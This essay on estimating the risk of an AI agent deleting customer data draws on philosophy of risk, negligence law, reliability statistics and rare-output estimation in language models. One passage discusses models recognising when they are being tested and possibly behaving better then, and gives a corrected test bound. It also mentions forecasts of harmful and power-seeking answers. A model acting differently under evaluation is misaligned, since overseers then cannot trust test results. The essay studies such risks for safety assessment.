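In *Varieties of Risk*, Ebert, Smith and Durbach (2020) asked 105 people in Britain about the two bombs. Most preferred to be near the second bomb, but most also judged the two risks equal, and only about a third called the first bomb riskier. Some people may not have believed the stipulated odds. A bookmaker had quoted Ebert and colleagues 5,000 to 1 for a result much like the football upset, and by assuming the same odds for each of the three events, they calculated a 1 in 125 billion probability that all three would happen. The survey therefore gives the modal account some support as a description of what people would rather face, but little as a description of what they mean by risk.

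On the modal account, the tester's demonstration matters because it shows how little would have to change for the agent to delete something. The risk is high if the trigger is an ordinary sentence that any customer might type, even if only one in 10 million ever does, but low if a deletion requires a stolen password, a forged email and a broken permission check on the same afternoon.

But no world is closer to the actual world than itself, so if the agent is in fact going to delete the customer's database tomorrow, the account makes the risk maximal today. Ebert and colleagues raise this objection with the example of a man who is about to drill into the wall of a 1970s house in Western Australia and wants to know the risk that it contains asbestos. If it does, the risk is as high as it can be. He can therefore judge the risk low only by assuming that there is no asbestos, which is what he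 was trying to find out. A defender can say that the man may reasonably judge the risk low and be wrong. But then the judgement "there is a low risk, though it may happen" could never be true of anything that does happen, and a company deciding whether to run an agent needs to be able to make that kind of judgement.

Ebert and colleagues suggest a normic account that avoids this problem. On this account, a harm is a high risk if it could occur without anything abnormal happening, where an abnormal event is one that needs a special explanation. A car failing to start needs such an explanation, such as a flat battery, but six particular numbers winning the lottery does not, because some six numbers had to win. The first bomb is again the riskier one. But abnormal things do happen, so the man with the drill can judge the risk of asbestos without first finding out whether it is there.

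It is unclear what the normic account implies for the agent. A missing database seems to need an explanation. But on this account, what is normal depends on the evidence, and once people know about the flaw, a deletion may be no more surprising than flickering lights in a house with bad wiring. *Uncertainty, Change, and Three Accounts of Risk*, a seminar paper, objects more generally that abnormal events may need no special explanation in an abnormal situation, so the need for one is an unreliable guide to what is normal. Some deletions might need none in any case, because a language model usually picks each word partly at random, and an unlucky draw might be the only cause.

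Both accounts also ignore differences that matter to the company. Ebert and colleagues add a third bomb, like the first except that the six numbers are drawn from 99 instead of 49, so the odds against it going off are about a billion to one. Most people would rather have that bomb in their town than the first. But the six numbers could come up just as easily in either draw, and would need no more explaining, so both accounts treat the two risks as the same. They also imply that an agent that deletes data through an unlucky draw once in 1,000 tasks is no riskier than one that does it once in 10 billion, even though the first would ruin the company and the second would almost certainly never delete anything.

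*Uncertainty, Change, and Three Accounts of Risk* gives a further reason not to make decisions this way. Two failures can be equally probable and equally bad even though one arises from an ordinary slip and the other only through a bizarre chain of events. The modal and normic accounts treat the bizarre failure as the smaller risk, and they must still do so if it is slightly worse, costing $51,000 instead of $50,000, for example. A company that always chose the smaller risk by these accounts would lose more money over time. The paper also argues that any event that would transform the world is by definition distant from the actual world, so the modal account would class it as a low risk. People who worry that AI could cause human extinction are unlikely to accept that as a reason to stop worrying.

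Ebert and colleagues prefer to recognise both the probabilistic and the normic notions of risk as legitimate, and leave open which is right for a given decision. Hirvelä and Paterson (2024), in *A unified theory of risk*, object that on both the modal and the normic account a single possible world can be enough to make something maximally risky. They combine closeness with the proportion of possible worlds in which the harm occurs. Smith (2026), in *Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk*, replies that reinterpreting maximal risk in the normic account can avoid such criticisms to an extent. Hirvelä and Paterson's proposal would bring back something like frequency, which seems right for the agent. An engineer can use the modal account to choose safeguards, by considering how many things would have to go wrong together, but she can't use it to work out whether an agent that will do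 a million tasks does more good than harm.

### What the law expects of someone who could foresee a harm

Courts have had to decide similar questions in negligence law. A person is generally liable only for harm that a reasonable person in the same position would have foreseen, and judges have had to decide how much attention a reasonable person must pay to a risk that is real but small.

In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), the House of Lords considered whether a cricket club was negligent after a ball hit out of its ground struck Bessie Stone on the road outside. Players had hit balls into that road about six times in some thirty years, so the club knew that it could happen and roughly how often. The judges found that the club had not been negligent, because the chance of hitting anyone was so small that a reasonable person could disregard it. Lord Reid added that he would not have excused a substantial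 risk because it was difficult to prevent, and that if people could not play cricket there without creating one, they should not play there at all.

The two *Wagon Mound* cases arose from one fire. In 1951 the crew of the ship *Wagon Mound* let furnace oil spill into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding, caught fire and did great damage. When the wharf's owners sued, the trial judge found that the ship's operators could not reasonably have known that such oil would burn on water. The Privy Council in London, which then heard appeals from Australia, held in 1961 that the operators were not liable for the fire, because they were responsible only for the kind of damage a reasonable person would have foreseen.

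The owners of two other ships damaged by the fire brought the second case, which the Privy Council decided in 1966. On different evidence, the trial judge found that a fire was possible, though only in very exceptional circumstances. This time the operators lost. Lord Reid explained that *Bolton v Stone* did not justify neglecting every small risk. A reasonable person neglects a real risk only for a valid reason, such as the considerable expense of removing it. The ship's engineer had no such reason, since he could have stopped the spill at no cost, and letting it continue was unlawful and wasted the oil.

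The cricket club had seen the failure happen in use and knew roughly how often, and it won its case. Nobody had given the ship's engineer a frequency, but liability required only that a competent engineer would have known the oil could burn, not that anyone had set fire to oil on that harbour before. A company is in a weaker position than the engineer if a tester has already caught its agent deleting data, since it knows of the failure from a demonstration.

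The American judge Learned Hand expressed a related idea as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while the man in charge of it was away. He let P stand for the probability that the barge would break away, L for the loss if it did, and B for the burden of taking adequate precautions. The owner is at fault for omitting a precaution if

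B < P × L

The formula is still useful when P is unknown. Dividing B by L gives the probability above which the precaution is worth taking, and the company can then ask whether it has good reason to think the true probability is lower. In the agent example, the backup system costs $1,000 and would save $50,000 for each deletion. Over a million tasks, it pays for itself if the agent deletes data more often than once in 50 million tasks. No feasible number of test runs would show that a failure the tester has already produced is rarer than that. The company should therefore buy the backup, even without knowing the frequency.

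If the only safeguard were an expensive one, such as a human reviewer at $4 a task, Hand's formula would give no clear answer about whether to use it. The reviewer would be worth paying for only if the agent would otherwise delete data more than once in 12,500 tasks, and the company doesn't know whether it would. The formula also doesn't determine who should bear the loss when a precaution isn't worth its cost, and someone who shares Lord Reid's view of substantial risks will reject the idea that a high price can always excuse the company.

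Under the rule from the *Wagon Mound*, a company may not ignore a small but real risk when removing it takes little effort or expense. Some philosophers want a stronger rule. *Against the De Minimis Principle* (Stefánsson and Lundgren, 2020) argues against any threshold below which people may ignore a risk, because such a rule either lets them ignore things they should not, such as a person's certain death, or is too hard for ordinary people to apply. *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* (Smith, 2022) defends ignoring some risks, but selects them by how abnormal the harm would be. *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* (Smith, 2024) takes a similar approach to the right not to be exposed to risk. The *Wagon Mound* rule leaves open whether a company may sometimes ignore a small risk, but requires a better reason than the risk's low probability.

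When liability depends on what was foreseeable, people can have an incentive not to find out about a risk. Lord Reid pointed out that the owners of the wharf had good reason not to argue that the fire was foreseeable. Their own manager had allowed the welding, so they would have been at fault too, which would have defeated their claim under New South Wales law at the time. An AI company might likewise prefer not to commission the tester. The law limits what the company gains by this, because liability depends on what a reasonable developer would have known, and a reasonable developer tests its agent. But it is far easier to prove that a company knew about a failure when its files contain a report of it.

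### Guarding against a known failure and watching for it

A company that knows about a failure can remove the permission that the failure depends on, put a check in front of the dangerous command, or tell customers what they are agreeing to. It can also log every deletion, have staff review each one promptly, and stop the agent when a deletion turns out to be unauthorised. After a few hundred thousand tasks, the company will know how often the failure happens.

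The value of a guard can be calculated even when the guard may be flawed. Suppose the company places a small program between the agent and the file system that is meant to refuse every deletion outside a temporary folder. If the agent attempts a wrongful deletion once in 1,000 tasks and the guard misses one in 1,000 of these, data will generally be lost more often than once in a million tasks, the rate found by multiplying the two. Littlewood and Rushby explain that some cases are harder than others, so a case that defeats one safeguard is more likely to defeat the next.

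They show that an engineer can multiply the failure rate of the complicated system by the probability that the simple one is imperfect. A perfect guard stops every wrongful deletion, and the engineer can assume that an imperfect one, at worst, fails whenever the agent does. If the agent attempts a wrongful deletion once in 1,000 tasks and there is a 1% chance that the guard has a flaw, the probability of losing data on any one task is at most 1 in 100,000, a tenth of break-even. The guard has to be simple for this argument to work. A second language model that judges whether the agent's commands look safe might be a useful check, but nobody could plausibly claim that it was perfect.

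That average includes a 1% chance that the guard has a flaw, in which case deletions could cost the company about $50 million over a million tasks. Littlewood and Rushby also caution that assessors' beliefs about the two quantities may not be independent. An assessor who has misunderstood how the company's file system works may be too optimistic about both the agent and the guard, and multiplying her estimates would then understate the danger. Even so, engineers can try to reduce a 1% doubt about a fifty-line program by inspecting the code or proving that it does what it should, which they can't do with the agent.

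### Failures missing from the list

A company that does this for one failure will probably do it for others and end up with a list, which makes it easy to reason badly about the total risk. Ebert and colleagues call one such mistake checklist reasoning. Someone worried about being late for a meeting hears that a car breakdown is unlikely and that a traffic jam is unlikely too, and concludes that the risk of being late is low without considering how the risks add up. Some regulators reason in much the same way when they set aside each risk that falls below a threshold, a practice that Ebert and colleagues trace to the US Food and Drug Administration in the 1960s.

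If risk is a matter of probability, checklist reasoning, which accepts a set of failures because each is acceptable alone, is invalid, because small probabilities add up. Suppose the agent has 200 known failures, each costing $50,000 and occurring once in a million tasks. Each is a hundred times rarer than the break-even frequency, so a reviewer who considers them one at a time will accept them all. But if no two occur in the same task, the agent fails once in 5,000 tasks, which is twice the break-even frequency. On the modal and normic accounts, checklist reasoning is valid because a set of failures is only as risky as its riskiest member. Ebert and colleagues count this in the accounts' favour, though they allow that checklist practices may need reform. For a company that pays for every failure, it is a reason to keep treating risk as a matter of probability.

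Even a correct total covers only the failures on the list. The guard that blocks deletions will not stop the agent from overwriting a customer's records with blanks or emailing them to the wrong person. Meanwhile, the company's log will show no deletions month after month, and managers may treat that as evidence that the agent is safe. Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category and Li and colleagues' statistical bound are both meant for unlisted failures, but a company that has put its effort into known failures may use neither.

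The number of reported failures also depends on how hard people looked. If one developer reports forty failures in its agent and another reports three, the first agent may be worse, or the first developer may have hired better testers. A customer can't tell which without knowing who tested each agent, for how long, and with what access. Without that information, a customer who chooses the agent with three reported failures may be rewarding the developer that searched less.

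## How far tests and expert judgment can bound the frequency

A company that knows its agent can delete a customer's data still needs some idea of how often it will. The agent deleted no customer data in 3,000 representative test runs, so the company can't estimate the frequency by counting deletions. It can, however, easily use those runs to calculate how high the frequency could plausibly be.

### The rule of three

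Suppose the agent deletes data in a fraction f of its tasks, and the result of one task has no influence on the next. The chance of n runs in a row without a deletion is then (1 − f)ⁿ, which shrinks as f grows. At some value of f, a clean record would be a 1-in-20 event:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When f is small, ln(1 − f) is almost exactly −f, so

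f ≈ 3 / n

If an agent completes n test runs without a failure, 3/n is a 95% upper bound on its failure frequency, a result statisticians call the rule of three. An agent with a higher frequency would fail at least once in more than 95% of such tests. For 3,000 clean runs, the bound is 1 in 1,000, ten times the break-even frequency of 1 in 10,000. The company would need about 30,000 clean runs to lower the bound to break-even, or about 46,000 for 99% confidence.

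A good agent can fail this test. One that deletes data once in 30,000 tasks, a third of the break-even rate, has only a 37% chance of completing 30,000 runs without a deletion. After one deletion the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the company would need about 47,000 runs in total, with no second deletion. The company should also fix the length of the test in advance, because a tester who stops as soon as the results look good will tend to report bounds that are too low.

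After 3,000 runs without a failure, the upper bound is 1 in 1,000 whether the agent never deletes anything or does so once in 5,000 tasks, so the bound is not an estimate of the frequency. If the company used the bound as its forecast for a million tasks, it would expect to lose $45 million. If it forecast no failures, it would expect to gain $5 million. The test record doesn't justify either forecast. The 95% confidence level means that, whatever the true rate is, the method gives a bound below it no more than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that this agent's rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound. Calculating that probability also requires stating how likely different rates seemed before the tests.

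The count also applies only to the version that the company tested. A retrained or repaired model is a new product, so on a strict view the count goes back to zero. If successive versions have behaved alike, the company has a reason to start testing the new one with some confidence. Without that evidence, it must repeat its 30,000 runs after every update. At a dollar a run, this would cost $30,000 each time, which is affordable for work worth $5 million.

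### When the acceptable rate is very low

Testing becomes less affordable as the failure becomes more severe. If each task earns b dollars and one failure costs L dollars, the break-even frequency is b/L, and the rule of three requires 3L/b clean runs. A deployment of N tasks earns Nb dollars before losses. The company therefore needs more test runs than there are tasks to perform whenever

L > Nb / 3

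Testing alone is impractical when one failure would cost more than a third of everything the agent could earn. For a million tasks at $5 each, that limit is about $1.7 million. If a deletion cost $50 million, the company would need 30 million test runs without a deletion to justify a million tasks.

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considered failure rates as low as one in a billion hours, the kind of target set for critical aircraft systems. To show such a rate with 95% confidence, by the rule of three, a single machine would have to run for about 340,000 years without a failure. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) showed that someone who starts with no view about the failure rate and sees t hours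 without a failure should give only even odds that the next t hours will also be free of failures. By the same reasoning, 3,000 clean runs justify about 50% confidence that the next 3,000 tasks will pass without a deletion, and about 0.3% confidence that the next million will.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the rule to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. American drivers were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take more than twelve years to drive that far.

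Driverless taxis have since made such distances realistic, because they accumulate miles in ordinary service. Waymo announced in July 2025 that its cars had passed 100 million miles. Even so, average human drivers would have about a one-in-three chance of covering that distance without a death. Less serious crashes happen more often, so researchers can learn more by counting them. Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (2025) compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human benchmarks and found substantially fewer crashes with injuries. Concluding that the cars also prevent deaths requires assuming that whatever prevents the injuries also works in the worst crashes.

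The company can do the same with its agent by counting attempts to delete the wrong file, including those that a permission check blocks. If attempts are a hundred times as common as real losses, they will show up in a much shorter test. But the company also needs to know how often an attempt leads to a loss, and it can't learn that from the attempts alone.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Evidence from outside the tests can reduce the number of test runs needed. Assessors usually express this evidence as a probability distribution over the possible failure frequencies, then update it with the test results. Few assessors could defend every detail of that distribution, and the details can greatly affect the result.

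Strigini, Littlewood, Zhao and other software reliability researchers developed *conservative Bayesian inference* to avoid this. The assessor states only what she can defend, for example that she is 90% confident the rate is no higher than 1 in 100,000. Of all the curves that fit that statement, she then uses the one that gives the worst answer. The fault-freeness calculation worked the same way, except that her statement was about a rate of exactly zero. Once a tester has shown that the fault exists, the assessor can't count on a rate of zero, but she may still have reason to be confident that the rate is low, for example if the tester had to combine three conditions that the company's records show hardly ever occur together.

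Write θ for her confidence that the rate is at most ε. The worst curve puts probability θ on ε itself and the rest on a single higher rate q. After n clean runs, the expected rate of deletion is

[θε(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)q(1 − q)ⁿ] / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)ⁿ]

and she chooses the q that makes this as large as possible. With θ at 90% and ε at 1 in 100,000, the worst q before any testing is 1, meaning an agent that deletes data every time, and the expected rate is just over 10%. After 3,000 clean runs such an agent is out of the question. The worst q is then about 1 in 2,800, and the expected rate is at most 23 in a million, well below the break-even rate of 100 in a million. So a modest number of tests can be worth a lot to someone who has good evidence of another kind.

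The method is only a partial remedy, because the answer depends heavily on θ, the assessor's confidence. At 50% confidence the worst expected rate after the same tests is about 103 in a million, slightly above break-even, and at 10% it is about 377 in a million. The assessor also needs to base her confidence on something other than the 3,000 runs, or she will count them twice.

### Estimating rare behaviour in AI models

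Testers can give a language model the same request thousands of times and count how often each kind of answer appears. With access to the model, they can also read the probability it assigns to any particular answer. They can therefore detect a possible failure that has not yet happened. Neither method is usually available for an aircraft computer.

In an early study, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate probabilities too small to measure by random sampling, using small models and a formally specified range of inputs. One approach, *importance sampling*, searches for inputs that produce the rare output, then adjusts the estimate to account for the search. Another fits a curve to the scores the model uses to compute its next word, then extends the curve to rarer outputs. Both did better than random sampling, and importance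 sampling did best.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how a model would behave over far more requests than a developer can test. For each test request, they measured the *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. Most of the danger often comes from the few requests with the highest elicitation probabilities. They therefore took the ten highest in the test sample, converted each probability p to a score −ln(−ln p), and fitted a straight line between the scores and the logarithm of the fraction of requests that score at least as high. Extending the line gives a forecast for a larger number of requests.

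For example, suppose the worst of 100 requests has an elicitation probability of 1%, and the worst of 1,000 has 10%. If the straight line continues, each tenfold increase in requests replaces the probability with its square root, so the forecast is about 32% for the worst of 10,000 requests and 56% for the worst of 100,000. A developer who had tried each of the 1,000 requests once might have seen no failure.

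Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated up to 100,000 requests for each substance, made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000, and checked them against the larger sets. For the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 requests, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to the whole sample. But the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were far off. In a separate test, they forecast how often different instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions. Those forecasts were fairly accurate, though a model's answers to such questions may not match how it behaves in actual use.

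A forecast within a factor of ten is good for a rare event, but an error of that size can change whether the company should use its agent. If the forecast failure rate is 1 in 30,000 and the true rate is 1 in 3,000, the company would expect a gain but take a large loss. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* also assumes that the test requests and the later requests come from the same population. Jones and colleagues did not study changes in that population or attackers who adapt to the model, and they checked forecasts only up to about a thousand times as many requests as they had tested.

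Researchers developed several more efficient methods in 2026. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applies importance sampling to a model's answers to a fixed request. The researchers shift the model's internal activity to make harmful answers common, sample from the altered model, and correct the count. If a harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely from the altered model as from the original, each appearance counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. At that probability, 500 samples from the original model would contain no harmful answer about 95% of the time. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than the brute-force method.

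Their brute-force results also show that testing a single answer per request can mislead. They put 313 harmful requests to five models that developers had trained to refuse them. With one answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 answers per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. A company that measured the deletion rate for one wording of a task would therefore know little about the rate for another.

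Testers who can't alter a model's internal activity can use the method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026), which breaks one small probability into several larger ones. A tester might find the worst tenth of the answers, search among similar requests for the worst tenth of those, and do this once more. If a fifth of the answers at that level count as failures, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000. The researchers used it to estimate how often twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave very long answers. Some estimates took as few as 200 trials.

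However, they generated their requests with a mathematical recipe rather than taking them from users. When they changed the recipe, the estimates changed substantially, and Eshra and colleagues advise against treating the figures as failure rates in actual use. Their method can show which of two agents is more prone to a failure under identical conditions. To find the expected number of deletions in a million tasks, the company would still need to know how its customers' requests compare with the artificial ones.

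There is also no neutral way to decide which estimator is best. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that an underestimate can miss a real failure, while an overestimate wastes effort on a false alarm. It proposes a scoring rule that can penalise one error more than the other. The company with the agent has far more to lose from an underestimate, so it should penalise that error more.

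### When tests stop resembling the work

All these calculations assume that the tests are representative of real use. Tests of ordinary work are not if some users are attackers. Suppose one task in 5,000 comes from someone trying to make the agent delete data, and half of these attempts succeed. Attackers alone then cause an average of one deletion per 10,000 tasks, which equals the break-even rate. If the company's test tasks all came from honest customers, 30,000 runs without a deletion would provide no evidence about the risk from attackers.

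Adding attacks to the tests helps only for a while. Touzet and colleagues give the example of a phishing detector. Attackers learn from their first hundred failures before making the next attempt, so a risk analyst who treats the attempts as independent trials with a constant success rate will underestimate the chance that one eventually gets through. The company should therefore not assume that a result against last month's attacks still holds.

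An agent that could only read files during its tests could not delete anything, so those runs can't bound its deletion rate once an administrator gives it write permission. Even if its tools stay the same, they may be connected to a larger database or run unattended overnight. The company can account for such changes by recording the agent's permissions with every test and counting only the runs whose permissions match its current ones.

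A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline. Models did better on transcripts of agents at work than on transcripts of ordinary conversations. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may well be better. But the study measured whether models could recognise a test when asked, which does not establish that they behave better when they recognise one.

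If a model does behave better, the rule of three needs a correction. Let r be the share of tests that the model recognises, and suppose it never fails in those. Only the other tests can reveal the failure, so the bound becomes

f ≈ 3 / [(1 − r)n]

If the agent recognises 90% of its 30,000 tests, the bound is 1 in 1,000, as if the company had run only 3,000. If it recognises all of them, the tests give no bound. Testers can make the tests more realistic, but they rarely know what share the agent recognises, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. A company that samples the agent's real work without alerting it avoids most of this problem, but finds failures after they have reached a customer.

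### Asking experts

When tests and records do not show how often the failure occurs, the company can ask people who understand the system. In a *Delphi study*, experts estimate separately, compare their reasons, and then revise their estimates. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses expert judgement to estimate the risks of nuclear plants, and several groups have tried it for AI.

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, ran a pilot study on one step of a cyberattack, in which a criminal group already inside a large company's systems tries to build and install working malware. Professional forecasters had put the group's chance of success at 25% without AI. The researchers showed cybersecurity experts five hacking exercises of increasing difficulty and asked, for each one, how likely the group was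 to succeed if it had an AI model that could solve that exercise but nothing harder. The estimates rose to 30–35% for the models of the time and 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest exercises. Only seven experts answered every question. Two of them had misunderstood what was being asked, and the other five disagreed widely.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, extended this from one step to whole attacks. They first chose nine scenarios and built a model of each. They then estimated the risk without AI and selected test scores that might indicate how much an AI model would help the attackers. Experts estimated how each part of the risk would change with those scores, and a computer simulation combined their answers. The yearly loss in a scenario is

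number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

An attacker has to complete every stage of the attack in order, so the chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each stage after succeeding at the earlier ones.

For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, the researchers approached 43 experts, and nine took part. Each had to give 50 sets of estimates, with a best guess, a plausible range and reasons. The experts agreed more on probabilities than on the number of attackers or the size of the damage. They also differed in how well they judged their own uncertainty. Some gave wider ranges when their guesses were far from the group's average, but others hardly did. One expert estimated a quantity at a third of its assumed value without AI.

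To save experts' time, Murray and colleagues also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five imaginary experts. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded when the simulation multiplied the estimates together, and the human experts' figures for the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the model's. For example, if one person's estimates of attackers, attempts and damage are each three times another's, their estimate of the loss is 27 times as high. The imaginary experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did, but this may only be because they were too alike, so it is weak evidence that they were right.

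Cybersecurity is one of the easier subjects for such a study, even though attackers seldom publish their failures. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that cybersecurity experts can draw on decades of incident records, whereas experts on biological weapons have to reason about attacks that have never happened. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), few people understand both AI and the relevant danger, and asking them properly is expensive. Broader questions allow a larger panel. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts estimated how severe the harm from various types of AI risk would be over five years. But a company could not use estimates for such broad categories to work out how often its own agent will delete data.

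The company could ask experts a narrower question by breaking the failure into steps. It might find from its logs that one task in ten gives the agent access to important data, and from a test of its permission check that one attempted wrongful deletion in ten gets through. It then needs experts to estimate only how often an agent with access attempts a wrongful deletion. If their estimates range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, the overall frequency is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. That whole range is below break-even, so the company can accept the experts' wide disagreement. As with the agent and its guard, though, it can't assume that the steps fail independently.

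For this reason, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend that assessors place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten, when there is little historical data. Their method is a version of probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft. It also requires assessors to write down the evidence and assumptions behind each choice.

### Whether a rough number is better than none

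Critics of quantitative risk models say the models turn guesses into figures that look like measurements. Even Touzet and colleagues, who favour such models, warn of *quantitative bias*, the tendency to give numbers too much weight because they look precise. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions yet on the exact results of their cyberattack models. But a manager who sees only a chart of expected losses may not know about a warning in the technical report.

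People can also choose numbers to suit themselves. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, warn of "risk hacking". If regulators let providers of AI systems decide how to quantify risk, providers have a reason to choose whichever method puts their systems in a less strictly regulated class. Similarly, a company that wanted to release its agent could lower its estimate of how often the agent fails by asking only optimistic experts, or by treating two safeguards that fail together as independent.

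The reply is that the decision depends on a number even if nobody states it. If the company runs its agent for profit, it is acting as though deletions happen less than once in 10,000 tasks. Murray and colleagues argue that published figures let experts find exactly where they disagree, which they cannot do with words like "low" and "moderate". Two managers might both call the risk low while one has 1 in 2,000 in mind and the other 1 in a million. Once they state their figures, they can see that they disagree about whether to use the agent, and they can look for evidence on the step they disagree about.

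This reply is a convincing reason to state estimates, but it does not make them accurate. Someone who states a number should therefore say how uncertain it is. Researchers often leave this out even when they have data. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, reviewed studies of bias in AI hiring tools and found that 75% of the results included no estimate of how much they might vary. They suggest giving a range of probabilities and saying whether the knowledge behind it is strong, moderate or weak.

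Suppose the experts' range for the agent's failure rate runs from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in a million. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 1 in 45,000, which would make the agent look well worth using. A manager who sees only that figure will not know that the experts think the rate could be as high as 1 in 2,000, five times the break-even rate.

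## Rules for choosing when the probability is a range or missing

The experts in the last example disagree by a factor of 500, and the manager still has to decide whether to release the agent. According to one school of thought, her decision will reveal a probability even if she doesn't state one. The philosopher Frank Ramsey, in *Truth and Probability* (1926), measured a belief by how far a person is prepared to act on it. If the manager is barely willing to risk $1 to win $2 on a bet that the agent will delete something this year, she gives that event a probability of 1/3.

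The statistician Bruno de Finetti argued that such betting rates have to obey the rules of probability, because someone whose rates break those rules would accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Suppose the manager would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the agent deletes data this year, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. If she buys both, she spends $1.20 and gets back $1, so she loses 20 cents whatever the agent does.

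Leonard Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), started from preferences instead. He assumed that, given any two options, a person prefers one or is indifferent between them, and that her preferences never go in a circle. He also assumed the *sure-thing principle*, which says that if two options have the same result in some event, that result should not affect the choice between them. For example, if two agents are equally useless when the network is down, what happens during an outage is no reason to prefer either. Savage proved that anyone who meets these and a few other conditions chooses as if she had given every event a probability and then picked the option with the highest expected utility, which is like expected value but allows for a dollar being worth more to a poor person than to a rich one. If he is right about what rationality requires, a rational manager always has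 a probability for the deletion, even if she has never seen a failure rate.

### Urns and tennis matches

The economist Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 paper *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* describes choices that no assignment of probabilities can explain. One urn holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion, and a second holds 50 of each. A player bets on a colour and wins $100 for drawing it. Most people do not mind which colour they bet on in either urn, but they would rather draw from the second urn whichever colour they bet on. Probabilities could explain this preference only if people thought both colours likelier in the second urn than in the first, which is impossible because the two probabilities add up to 1 in each urn.

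Knight had imagined almost the same comparison and supposed that someone who did not know the proportion would have to bet as though the colours were equally likely, but Ellsberg's respondents did not feel obliged to. They were only a little less reluctant to use the first urn even after a sample of two or four balls, half of them red.

His other example tests the sure-thing principle. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but also prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". If r, b and y are the probabilities of the three colours, the first preference requires r > b, and the second requires b + y > r + y, which means b > r. The second pair of bets adds yellow as a winning colour to both bets in the first pair, so under the sure-thing principle the preference should not change.

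Ellsberg attributed these choices to *ambiguity*, a quality that depends on the amount, type, reliability and unanimity of the information behind a probability. Ambiguity can be high even with plenty of data, if the data conflict. His examples included the results of research and the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent, and a company has to deal with both when it releases an agent that attackers will study.

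He gathered the answers informally, but many came from experts, including Savage himself, who had thought about the axioms and still wanted to violate them. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, call the phenomenon ubiquitous in the real world, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) cites experiments suggesting that it is less common than people think. The encyclopedia also reports that the choices can be explained without giving up probabilities, because people who are offered a bet may suspect that whoever offers it has an advantage. A customer has similar grounds for suspicion if a company sells her an AI agent and won't discuss its failure rate.

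*Unreliable probabilities, risk taking, and decision making* (Gärdenfors and Sahlin, 1982) gives an example without an urn that someone might have rigged. Miss Julie is invited to bet on three tennis matches. She knows a great deal about the players in the first match, and thinks they are so evenly matched that chance will decide it. She knows nothing about the players in the second. In the third, she has heard that one player is excellent and the other an amateur, but not which is which. She has no more reason to back one player than the other in any of the matches, so if she had to give each player a single probability of winning, it would be 1/2 every time. Yet it seems reasonable for her to bet on the first match and decline the others.

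People who believe in single probabilities can point out that Julie's three beliefs would respond differently to evidence. A few games of the third match would tell her who was going to win, but a few games of the first would hardly change her mind. The two analysts with the same average failure rate differ in the same way, since one of them expected to learn the answer within a few thousand tasks. This difference explains why Julie should watch before betting if she can, but not why she should prefer the first match when she must place a single bet beforehand.

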